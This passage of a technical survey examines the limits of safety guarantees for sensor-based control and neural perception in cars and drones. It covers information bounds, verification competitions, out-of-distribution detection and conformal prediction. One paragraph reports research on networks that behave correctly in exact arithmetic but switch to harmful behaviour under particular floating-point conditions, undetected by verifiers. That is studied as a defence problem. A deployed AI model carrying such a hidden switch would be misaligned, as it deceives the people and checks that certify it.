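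The bound also rises to 1, and so rules nothing out, once the sensor's information reaches log₂(1/blind score). If a blind car would avoid a collision one time in a thousand, this threshold is only about 10 bits. A camera image easily carries more than that about the colours and positions of parked cars, most of it irrelevant to avoiding a collision. Researchers could define the state more narrowly, for example as whether a child is in the lane, but their sensor model would then have to average over everything else that affects the image.

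Very low crash rates would also require an extremely precise estimate of the sensor's information. In the left-or-right example, a sensor that allows at best one failure in a million carries about 0.99998 bits, so an error of 0.00002 bits could make the limit disappear.

An error in the sensor model can make the result wrong in either direction. If the model overestimates how much fog degrades the images, a real car might beat the supposed limit, and if it underestimates the effect, the limit will be too loose. Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching a family of possible sensor models but have not yet done so.

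### When good control makes readings less informative

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) extends the approach to continuous actions and unbounded costs. It also addresses one reason the earlier limits are often loose, which is that they are calculated from the information a sensor would provide about an uncontrolled system.

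Suppose a car measures its position in the lane with a typical error of 10 cm. If nobody steers, its position might vary by about 3 m, and each reading provides about 4.9 bits of information. A good controller keeps the variation to about 20 cm, so each reading provides only 1.2 bits. The old calculation greatly overstates how much information a well-controlled car could get from the sensor.

Pacelli and Theodorou's bound says that, for every β > 0,

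lowest average cost ≥ min over blind plans u of { −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βJ(u))] } − I/β

Here J(u) is the random cost of plan u, and I is an upper limit on the total information from all readings, measured with natural logarithms. The first term is an optimistic average of a blind plan's cost, because it gives extra weight to low-cost runs. The second term accounts for how much the sensor can reduce the cost.

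The cost also limits I, the information that the sensor readings can provide. A controller that achieves a low cost J must keep the system close to its target, which limits how much information the readings can provide. That limit implies a minimum cost. If the minimum is higher than J, no such controller exists. A simple numerical search finds the lowest cost that passes this test.

For a one-dimensional problem with a known optimum, the new bound reached over 80% of the optimal cost when the sensor was very noisy. Pacelli and Theodorou also simulated a car steering round a figure of eight with a sensor that reported its position but not its heading. At the lowest noise level, the bound was only about 10% of the cost of a practical controller, so the true optimum could lie anywhere between the two. When they used the information for an uncontrolled car, the bound was negative and therefore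 useless. The car calculation also relied on a constant estimated from samples, so its result is not yet a rigorous certificate.

### Systems that need constant correction

Some machines, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, move away from their target unless a controller keeps correcting them. If the error doubles between readings, the controller needs at least one new bit of information per reading to keep the error from growing. This follows from the data-rate theorem, a long-established result in control theory about the communication link between a perfect sensor and a controller.

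*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar limit for the sensor itself. Each unstable part of a linear system grows by some factor |λᵢ| per step. The sensor must provide at least Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step on average, or no controller can keep the average squared error bounded. In the proof, the system's motion adds this much uncertainty at every step, and if the sensor's readings remove less than that, uncertainty grows forever.

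The result gives engineers a test they can run before designing a controller. Suppose a sensor's output saturates at −1 and +1 and has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sensor provides at most half a bit per reading, so it cannot control a system whose error doubles at each step. Passing the test does not guarantee safety, because a bounded error can still be several metres.

### The cost of delay

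Old information makes control harder too. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain this with a person balancing a stick on one hand. If the delay between seeing and moving is τ, and a small uncorrected tilt grows in proportion to e^(pt), then for every linear controller, some measurement errors make the stick sway by at least e^(τp) times the size of the error.

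Shorter sticks fall faster, so p is larger. The table gives the minimum amplification for an arm with an effective mass of 3.25 kg and a 0.1 kg stick. (The effective length in the formula is two thirds of the stick's actual length.)

| Effective length | 0.2 s delay | 0.3 s delay | 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 m | 3.6 | 6.7 | 24 |

The minimum also depends on where the person looks. With an effective length of 1 m and a delay of 0.3 seconds, looking at a point 50 cm up the stick raises the minimum from 2.6 to about 16. Halving the stick and watching its upper part raises the minimum only to 3.9.

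Delay also limits how fast a drone can fly among obstacles it must first detect. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) describes an upper bound on speed that depends on sensing range and perception delay, and extends it to include the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can move sideways. In a simplified version without tilting, a drone that sees 5 m ahead and must move 0.5 m sideways, accelerating at 10 m/s², needs 0.32 seconds to do so. It can fly at up to 12 m/s with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and at up to 16 m/s with no delay. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) extends the analysis to moving obstacles and adds the time the tracking software takes to confirm that an obstacle is real.

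An unreliable detector causes further delay if the drone needs several frames to detect an obstacle reliably. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024) calculates the number of frames N from the condition (1 − D)ᴺ ≤ 1 − Dₛ, where D is the chance of detecting an obstacle in one frame and Dₛ is the chance required for safe flight. To reach 99.9%, a detector with D = 90% needs three frames and one with D = 70% needs six. At 30 frames a second, the extra three frames would cut the drone's top speed from 12 to about 10 m/s. The formula assumes that misses are independent, so it fails for a wire too thin for the camera to pick up in any frame.

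Large AI models can make the delay much longer. The robot in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) identifies hazards with a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text. Each answer takes about 3 seconds. At its top speed of 0.35 m/s, the robot travels about a metre in that time, so it gets three answers before it reaches an obstacle 4 m away.

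## Can a perception algorithm be guaranteed to give the right answer?

Perception software may misread sensor data even when the data contain all the information a car needs. Some of this software is geometric and solves equations to locate the vehicle or align laser scans with each other. The rest is mostly neural networks, which learn from examples to recognise things such as pedestrians and traffic signs.

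### Fitting a line through bad data

A car can estimate its heading by fitting a straight line to laser readings from the kerb. Suppose four readings, taken 0, 1, 2 and 3 m ahead, lie exactly on the kerb. A fifth, 10 m ahead, comes from a parked bicycle 5 m to the side. A reading like this, which is unrelated to what the car is measuring, is an outlier.

The usual method, least squares, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Here that line points about 28 degrees away from the kerb.

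Dropping the reading that fits worst and trying again, an obvious remedy, fails here. The bicycle has pulled the line so close to itself that its own error is only 0.32 m, while the correct reading at 3 m is off by 0.89 m, so the algorithm drops the correct reading. If it continues until every remaining reading fits to within 10 cm, it also drops the readings at 2 m and 1 m, leaving a line that passes exactly through the bicycle and one point on the kerb.

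A computer can try all 32 ways of choosing which of five readings to keep, but with 100 readings there are about 10³⁰ ways. In *Outlier-Robust Spatial Perception*, Tzoumas, Antonante and Carlone (2019) studied the general problem of rejecting as few measurements as possible while keeping the total squared error of the rest within a set limit. They proved that no fast algorithm can approximate the best answer in the worst case, even when each measurement depends on the unknowns only through a weighted sum.

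"Fast" here includes quasi-polynomial time, which is 2 raised to a fixed power of log m, where m is the number of measurements. Antonante, Tzoumas and colleagues (2020), in *Outlier-Robust Estimation*, also allow the algorithm to reject λ times as many measurements as necessary and to exceed the best squared error by an amount p. They prove that no quasi-polynomial algorithm always succeeds, for some p that is polynomial in m and some λ that grows faster than any fixed power of log m. This remains true if the algorithm is told how many outliers there are, or if the good measurements are guaranteed to fit perfectly.

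The theorem assumes that some problems in NP have no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithm, which is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 takes far more than quasi-polynomial time, so it does not refute this assumption.

The hard cases arise only when the number of unknowns grows. Fitting a line involves only two unknowns, so if the good readings fit perfectly, a program can try every pair of readings and count how many others lie on the line through them. For 100 readings, that is 4,950 pairs. Aligning two scans involves six unknowns, and three correctly matched points are enough to determine them. But a car that builds a map as it drives might have to estimate 1,000 past positions and orientations at once, or 6,000 unknowns. The theorem is therefore a more serious obstacle for mapping than for aligning two scans.

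### Checking an answer after computing it

A popular method called RANSAC picks a few measurements at random, fits a model to them, counts how many other measurements agree with it, and repeats. If 90% of the matched points in a scan are wrong, three random picks are all correct about one time in a thousand. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of finding at least one correct triple is only 63%.

Tzoumas and colleagues' algorithm, ADAPT, starts from all the measurements and gradually lowers the error it tolerates. It can restore measurements it rejected earlier. On a scan of 453 points, it made almost no error with up to 90% outliers, while RANSAC, limited to 1,000 attempts, did clearly worse. But on real camera footage, ADAPT made large position errors in 10% of frames, compared with 1% for a version of RANSAC.

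Results like these do not guarantee the next answer, so Tzoumas and colleagues also provide a check for each one. Let r(∅) be the smallest total squared error when the algorithm keeps every measurement, and r(O) the smallest after it rejects a set O. The check calculates

χ = r(O) / (r(∅) − r(O)).

Rejecting a different set of the same number of measurements might have reduced the error further. By the theorem, the algorithm has missed at most a fraction χ of the largest possible reduction. This holds for any method of choosing O, and the calculation takes almost no time.

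In the kerb example, r(∅) is 1.59. Rejecting the bicycle brings the error to 0, so χ = 0, which proves that no other single rejection would have been better. Rejecting the correct reading at 3 m instead leaves an error of 0.60 and gives χ = 0.60, a clear warning that another rejection may be better.

The line through the bicycle also gets χ = 0, because two points always fit a line perfectly. The check shows how consistent the remaining measurements are with one another, but consistent measurements can still give a wrong answer.

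Even an exact solution to the optimisation problem can be wrong. Antonante and colleagues give an example in which the true value is 0 and three measurements read 0, 0 and 4. With a limit of 11.35 on the total squared error, the best solution keeps all three measurements, because their average of 1.33 gives a total of 10.67. A formulation that instead adds a fixed penalty for each rejected measurement rejects the 4 and returns the correct value.

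Outliers are especially dangerous when they fit the same wrong answer. If 60 of a car's 100 laser points fall on a lorry moving alongside, the largest consistent set of points describes the car's motion relative to the lorry. A proof that the car has located itself correctly therefore needs an assumption about the outliers, for example that no large group of them fits a single motion.

### Why verifying a neural network is hard

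A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is active when its total is positive and inactive when its total is negative.

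Suppose a small network receives a car's offset from the centre of its lane, x, which is between −1 and 1 m. Its two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and it outputs their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

If only the first neuron is active, the output is x, and if only the second is active, the output is −x. Both are at most 1. If x = 0, the output is 0. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states.

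Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that this difficulty is fundamental. They asked whether any input within a given range leads to an output within a given range, such as a forbidden one, and showed that the question is NP-complete. Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

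y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network computes 1 − q for a negated variable and adds up the results for all the clauses. With n clauses, the output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. (Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

An input that produces a forbidden output is a short proof that the network is unsafe, since anyone can check it by running the network on that input. A safe network may have no comparably short proof of its safety.

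Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version, also fills a gap in an earlier proof by showing that if a suitable input exists, at least one has a short description.

Having few inputs helps. A single layer of 300 neurons with five inputs divides the input space into at most about 20 billion linear pieces, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. But a camera image can have more than 100,000 inputs.

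### What verifiers can handle

An exact verifier tries to avoid examining most of the cases. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing neuron values that break the ReLU rule and repairing them one by one. It splits a neuron into two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

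Other verifiers calculate bounds that may be too wide. In the two-neuron example, each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too wide to prove a limit of 1.5, because the calculation ignores that the two neurons are never both active. A verifier of this kind is sound but incomplete. But if it splits the input range at zero, it gets a bound of 1 for each half, which proves the limit. The best current tools combine fast bounds with repeated splitting, a method called branch and bound.

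*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how these methods performed on the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 problems, found a counterexample in 1,182 and left 209 undecided. The table shows its results for some of the networks.

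| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between 1 and 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
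| Reduced YOLO, object detector | – | Still detects the same object after small changes to the image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same answer after small changes to the image | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. Some of its properties originally took days to check, but three tools can now settle all 186 problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

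The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The small transformers have about a two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed the easy ones. The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for driving. Two of the three classifiers recognise more than 95% of German signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN proved none of the properties and refuted 80% of them.

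Verifiers can themselves make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. However, the α,β-CROWN team warns that these problems may not expose an unsound verifier, because the team had left out most cases with known counterexamples. The organisers eventually want every claim of safety to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

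### Verified mathematics and deployed software

Most verifiers prove theorems about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, in double precision, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³.

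Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but switch to harmful behaviour when they detect a particular order or precision of calculation. None of the verifiers tested detected the switch.

Rounding seems much less dangerous when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers. The program calculates a number L that limits how fast the gap between the top score and any other score can change as the image changes. If the gap is larger than Lε, no change of size ε can alter the answer. Murray found certified images for which rounding broke this guarantee, but only for changes of 0.000002 or less. For handwritten digits the usual ε is 0.3,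 and at that size a search found no failures among the certified test images.

Murray then tampered with the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect at the output. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies the rounding errors about a millionfold. The altered network still classified 98.33% of digits correctly, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. A manufacturer that gets its network from someone else therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than one that trains its own.

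The rounding problem can be solved for some simple networks. Murray calculates how much rounding can change the scores and requires a correspondingly larger gap between them. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted.

### Must harmful perturbations exist?

For some kinds of data, every classifier that makes any errors at all must have errors close to most of its inputs. The simplest case follows from a classical theorem of geometry, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose each input consists of many independent, normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, then the fraction of inputs within a distance ε of an error is at least

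Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If a classifier is wrong on one input in a thousand, at least half of all inputs lie within 3.1 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 5.4. These distances are tiny in high dimensions. An input of 150,528 numbers, the size VGG16 takes, has a typical length of √150,528 ≈ 388, so a change of less than 1% of that length is enough to turn at least half of all inputs into errors. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only increases the distance for half of all inputs from 3.1 to 4.8.

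To understand why, suppose the classifier is wrong whenever the first number is above 3.1, which happens in about one input in a thousand. The first number is above 0 in half of all inputs, and raising it by 3.1 in any of these produces an error. By the theorem, no other arrangement of the same number of errors keeps them further from the rest of the inputs. Similar theorems hold for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube in many dimensions.

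The main objection is that natural images don't resemble images made of independent random numbers, which look like television static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. At the opposite extreme from static, every image would be a plain grey card and only its shade would vary. A classifier could then average all the pixel values, and shifting that average by 3.1 would require a total change of at least 3.1 × 388, or about 1,200, which anyone would notice.

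Photographs lie somewhere between static and grey cards, and nobody has a formula for their distribution, so we can't tell what limit the theorem implies for them. Changing each pixel value by 1/255 rarely changes people's judgements, which suggests that much more robust classifiers are possible.

Current networks seem to lose accuracy as they are made more robust. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would make the answer wrong. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved robustness to changes of that size for 35.5%. The theorem does not establish how much of this loss is unavoidable even with better training.

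### No formula for a pedestrian

The properties of ACAS Xu are easy to write down because its inputs are physical quantities. One property requires the network to report no conflict whenever the other aircraft is far enough away, and a verifier can check this over a whole range of distances, angles and speeds.

The corresponding property for a pedestrian detector would be that it reports a pedestrian in every image that shows one. To check this, a verifier needs a mathematical description of all such images, and no one knows how to write one, which is why engineers train a network on examples instead.

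Most proofs about image networks therefore establish a substitute property, that the network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance ε of an image x that a person has labelled. One such proof can cover far more images than any test. For an image of 3,072 pixel values, each of which may rise or fall by 1/255, it covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images.

But these images all look the same to a person. If the pedestrian moves slightly or it starts to rain, many pixel values change by much more than 1/255, and the proof no longer applies. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements, but only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

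A stable network can also be wrong. For example, a network that reports a clear road for every image is perfectly stable. Requiring the correct label for x excludes this network, but the proof then depends on a person having labelled the image correctly, and it covers only images close to ones already collected. Recognising an unfamiliar image is a separate problem for the car.

Some researchers use a second neural network to define the set of images a verifier must check. In one competition problem, this generator takes a distance and four random numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. The verifier must prove that the network under test estimates the distance correctly for every image the generator can produce from a given range of inputs. Across 21 such problems, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved this in eight, disproved it in twelve and left one undecided.

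This specification is about distance, which matters more for safety than the stability of individual pixels. But five numbers cannot describe everything a camera might record on a road. If the generator never produces an image of an overturned lorry, the proof does not cover overturned lorries.

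## Can a system know when its perception has failed?

If a car could detect that its perception was failing, even on a kind of image that no proof covered, it could slow down or stop. Engineers would then not have to prove that the network interprets every possible image correctly.

### What a reliable warning would be worth

The braking guarantee for the car at the crossing assumes that perception detects each person from at least 40 m away. Suppose this assumption fails on one approach in a thousand, and a warning catches 99% of these failures early enough for the car to stop. A failure without a timely warning then happens on one approach in 100,000. The proof has to cover the emergency stop and the approaches without a warning, but not how the network works.

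*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system for small drones. A person watches a drone fly, possibly in simulation, and stops the flight when it looks unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at that moment. On later flights, it raises an alert if the drone gets close to a stored state, and the alert can trigger a backup mode that steers towards states from safe flights.

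A warning must also stay off when perception is working, or the car would never move. The hard part is keeping both missed failures and false alarms rare.

### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

One approach is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when a program can learn to detect them without seeing any in training.

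Let π be the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system meets in use. A detector h has the risk

R(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h),

where R_in is its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the fraction of unfamiliar inputs it misses. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given n familiar examples, produces a detector whose average risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most ε(n), and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to work for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration, and for every π.

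Many learning methods for ordinary classification meet a similar standard wherever the data comes from. Fang and colleagues proved that no out-of-distribution detection method can, except in trivial cases.

The simplest obstacle is that some familiar and unfamiliar images look identical. Suppose 10% of familiar images are a uniform grey because of fog, and 30% of unfamiliar images are the same grey because of smoke from a fire. A detector that accepts grey images misses 30% of unfamiliar images, and one that flags them raises a false alarm on 10% of familiar images. If π is the proportion of images that are unfamiliar, then even with no other mistakes, accepting grey images gives a risk of 0.3π and flagging them gives 0.1(1 − π).

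Some error is therefore unavoidable. The program also cannot learn which choice is better, because that depends on whether π is below a quarter, and the familiar examples contain no information about π. A cautious designer could flag every grey image, but then the car would stop whenever it was foggy.

Fang and colleagues proved that even without the overlap, neural networks of a fixed size cannot, in general, learn detection if there are infinitely many possible inputs. If there are finitely many, a large enough network can learn it. A camera produces only finitely many images, but even a tiny one with 3,072 pixel values and 256 levels for each can produce about 10⁷³⁹⁸, so a method that must first be trained on most of the familiar images would be useless.

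### When detection is learnable

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the detector can be any size. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for one tiny gap, and all unfamiliar inputs fall in that gap. A thousand familiar examples leave about a thousand spaces between neighbouring numbers, and the gap could be in any of them. No number of examples is guaranteed to locate the gap, because it could always be narrower than the spaces between them.

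If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, no method can guarantee a risk below 9% in every case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A program that never raises an alarm already has a risk of only 10%.

Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguished two standards of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops with an accurate enough detector, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. A manufacturer could use a non-uniform method but could not plan in advance how much data to collect.

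| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
| The probability density of familiar (or of unfamiliar) inputs varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
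| Familiar inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a probability density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If a gap separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, a simple detector can draw a ball of radius τ around each familiar example and flag every input outside the balls. Because of the gap, no unfamiliar input can be inside a ball, so the detector never misses one. False alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the familiar region.

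This can take a lot of examples. Suppose a network summarises each image as 10 numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is 0.32. Dividing each range into tenths gives 10 billion cells, each just small enough for one example to cover. If familiar images are spread over most of these cells, the program needs billions of examples.

The larger problem is that engineers have to know τ in advance, which requires an assumption about inputs that nobody has collected. A wide gap is plausible in a common benchmark that compares handwritten digits with photographs of textures. But on the road, a pedestrian in an unusual costume may look only slightly different from familiar pedestrians. Fang and colleagues describe the theory of such close cases as an open question.

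Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. If so, a good benchmark score supports a safety claim only to the extent that the data encountered on the road shares those properties.

### Putting a bound on the error

Engineers can estimate how wrong an output might be instead of checking whether the input is unfamiliar. Conformal prediction provides error bounds with guaranteed average coverage, meaning that they contain the true value at least a stated fraction of the time.

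Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers collect 99 calibration cases that they did not use for training, measure the true distances, and sort the network's errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m, the car adds a margin of 0.8 m on either side of each new estimate. The interval then has at least a 95% chance of containing the true distance.

The proof needs only one assumption, that the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on. For n calibration errors without ties, the chance that the new error is no larger than the kth smallest is

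P(s_new ≤ s_(k)) = k/(n + 1).

For coverage of at least 1 − α, engineers set k to (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Ties can only increase the coverage.

The guarantee holds for any network because a worse network gets a wider margin. This makes conformal bounds attractive for the perception part of a proof about a whole vehicle. But the 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage for one set typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points.

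### The price of a rare-event claim

If k is larger than n, there is no kth smallest error, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound therefore requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 19 for an error rate of 5%, 99 for 1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. With exactly 999,999 cases, the margin is the largest error in the set, so one wrongly measured distance could make it too wide to be useful.

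Warning systems are harder to calibrate, because the calibration cases have to be dangerous ones. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tuned a driver warning system in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. The system predicts where nearby vehicles will go and scores how close they will come. It compares each new score with the scores from past dangerous situations, so that it misses at most a chosen fraction of new dangerous situations. With only 50 to 70 dangerous examples from one set of driving recordings, the miss rate stayed within the proved limit and the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

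These results were for miss rates of a few per cent. Luo and colleagues also proved that if a warning rule only ranks a new score among T dangerous examples and guarantees a miss rate of ε, it must raise false alarms in at least a fraction 1 − (T + 1)ε of safe situations. With 50 examples and a miss rate of one in a thousand, that fraction is about 95%. For a miss rate of one in a million, a manufacturer would need about a million dangerous examples to avoid almost constant warnings.

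The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the warnings are useful. In a test with a robot gripper, Luo and colleagues replaced the predicted chance of a successful grasp with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised an alarm for 90% to 95% of the grasps that would have succeeded.

### Why 99% coverage can mean 80% at night

Suppose a car does 95% of its driving by day, when its error bounds are always right, and 5% at night, when they are right only 80% of the time. The average coverage is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 80% = 99%, so the car meets a 99% guarantee even though one in five of its bounds is wrong at night.

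Engineers can fix this problem by calibrating separately for day and night. The same method works for any list of groups chosen in advance, but each group needs its own calibration cases. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as darkness, rain and a wet lens, give 1,024 groups. At 99% coverage, they need over 100,000 cases in total, and some combinations are very rare.

Ideally, a bound would have 99% coverage in each individual situation. Vladimir Vovk, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee this for every data distribution without giving useless bounds. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) restates their result. If situations vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length in almost every situation.

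This is because any given exact combination of light, weather and positions is almost certainly missing from the calibration data. Suppose a second world is identical to ours except that, in a tiny range of situations around one such combination, the true distance is 50 m more than the network's estimate. If that range comes up once in a billion trips, 10,000 calibration cases will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method will give the same interval in both. To be valid in the second world, the interval has to include an error of 50 m. The same argument applies to an error of any size.

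Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of cases. An easy but wasteful way to meet it is to keep the overall error rate at or below αδ. Then even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is at most α. With this method, 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of driving would require the car to have 99.95% coverage overall.

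Without assumptions, provably no method can give essentially shorter intervals on average than this one. Engineers can do better only if they limit the groups to a sufficiently simple collection, such as sets of similar situations, and have enough data.

### Weaker guarantees for individual situations

Recent methods aim for a guarantee between average coverage and coverage in every situation. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) treats the error rate as a function of the situation and limits the overall size of that function, for example its root mean square. In the day and night example, an average error rate of 1% allows 20% at night, whereas a root mean square of 1% allows at most about 4.5%. The guarantee is exact for a finite number of calibration cases and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But it applies to error rates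 averaged over similar situations, so it can still miss a high error rate in a small enough range of situations.

Other methods give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current one. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides the resulting coverage error into three parts. One comes from imperfect learning of the score that measures how unusual an answer is, one from having too few calibration cases, and one from the mismatch between the weighted cases and the current one. Under assumptions such as smoothness, all three can shrink to zero as the data grow. For a fixed amount of data, using only very similar cases reduces the mismatch but leaves fewer cases to calibrate on.

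Engineers can also look for inputs where coverage is poor. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict the coverage for each input. This could reveal poor coverage at night even if nobody had thought to check for it. However, the second model can also be wrong, especially about situations that are rare in its training data.

### Correlated frames

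Exchangeability fails if the order of the data matters. At 30 frames a second, a million camera frames take about nine hours to record, and neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If the detector misses a cyclist in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next. A million frames therefore provide far less evidence than a million separate cases would.

Luo and colleagues dealt with this by taking only one vehicle's path from each recorded scene. The guarantee then holds for any single new situation, but failures can still come in clusters. They argue that such clusters matter little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. A hundred cars might all fail in the same fog. The miss rate varied little between trials in their tests, but they had shuffled the scenes, which would tend to spread clustered failures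 across the trials.

Conformal prediction often works well on correlated data even without such precautions. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain this with a "switch coefficient", which measures how much the statistics of a recording change if one deletes a block from the middle and swaps the two remaining pieces. If the change is small, little coverage is lost. In their simplest example, each error is related only to the t errors before it, and the loss is roughly proportional to t/n. An earlier bound was proportional to the square root of this ratio.

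With t = 100 and n = 10,000, t/n is 1% and its square root is 10%. A loss of one percentage point hardly matters if the target is 90% coverage, but it is 10,000 times too large if the permitted error rate is one in a million. Reducing t/n to one in a million would take 100 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous recording.

Correlation between cases also makes it harder to tell whether a guarantee is holding. Suppose a system with a 90% coverage guarantee achieves 85% over 400 test cases, after calibration on 1,000. If the cases are independent, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the shortfall is suspicious. If correlation triples the standard error, the shortfall could easily be chance. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows how to estimate the standard error from blocks of calibration data. It also shows that if correlations fade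 very slowly, coverage may not follow a bell curve, and collecting more data helps much less. In one such case, halving the uncertainty takes 32 times as much data instead of four times.

### A changing environment

A change in the surroundings can do more damage than correlation. Suppose winter raises the share of night driving from 5% to 30%. The car's average coverage falls from 99% to 94%, even though its performance by day and by night hasn't changed. Engineers who know the new mix can correct for this by giving the night-time calibration cases more weight. But reweighting can't correct for snow-covered roads if the calibration data contain no snow.

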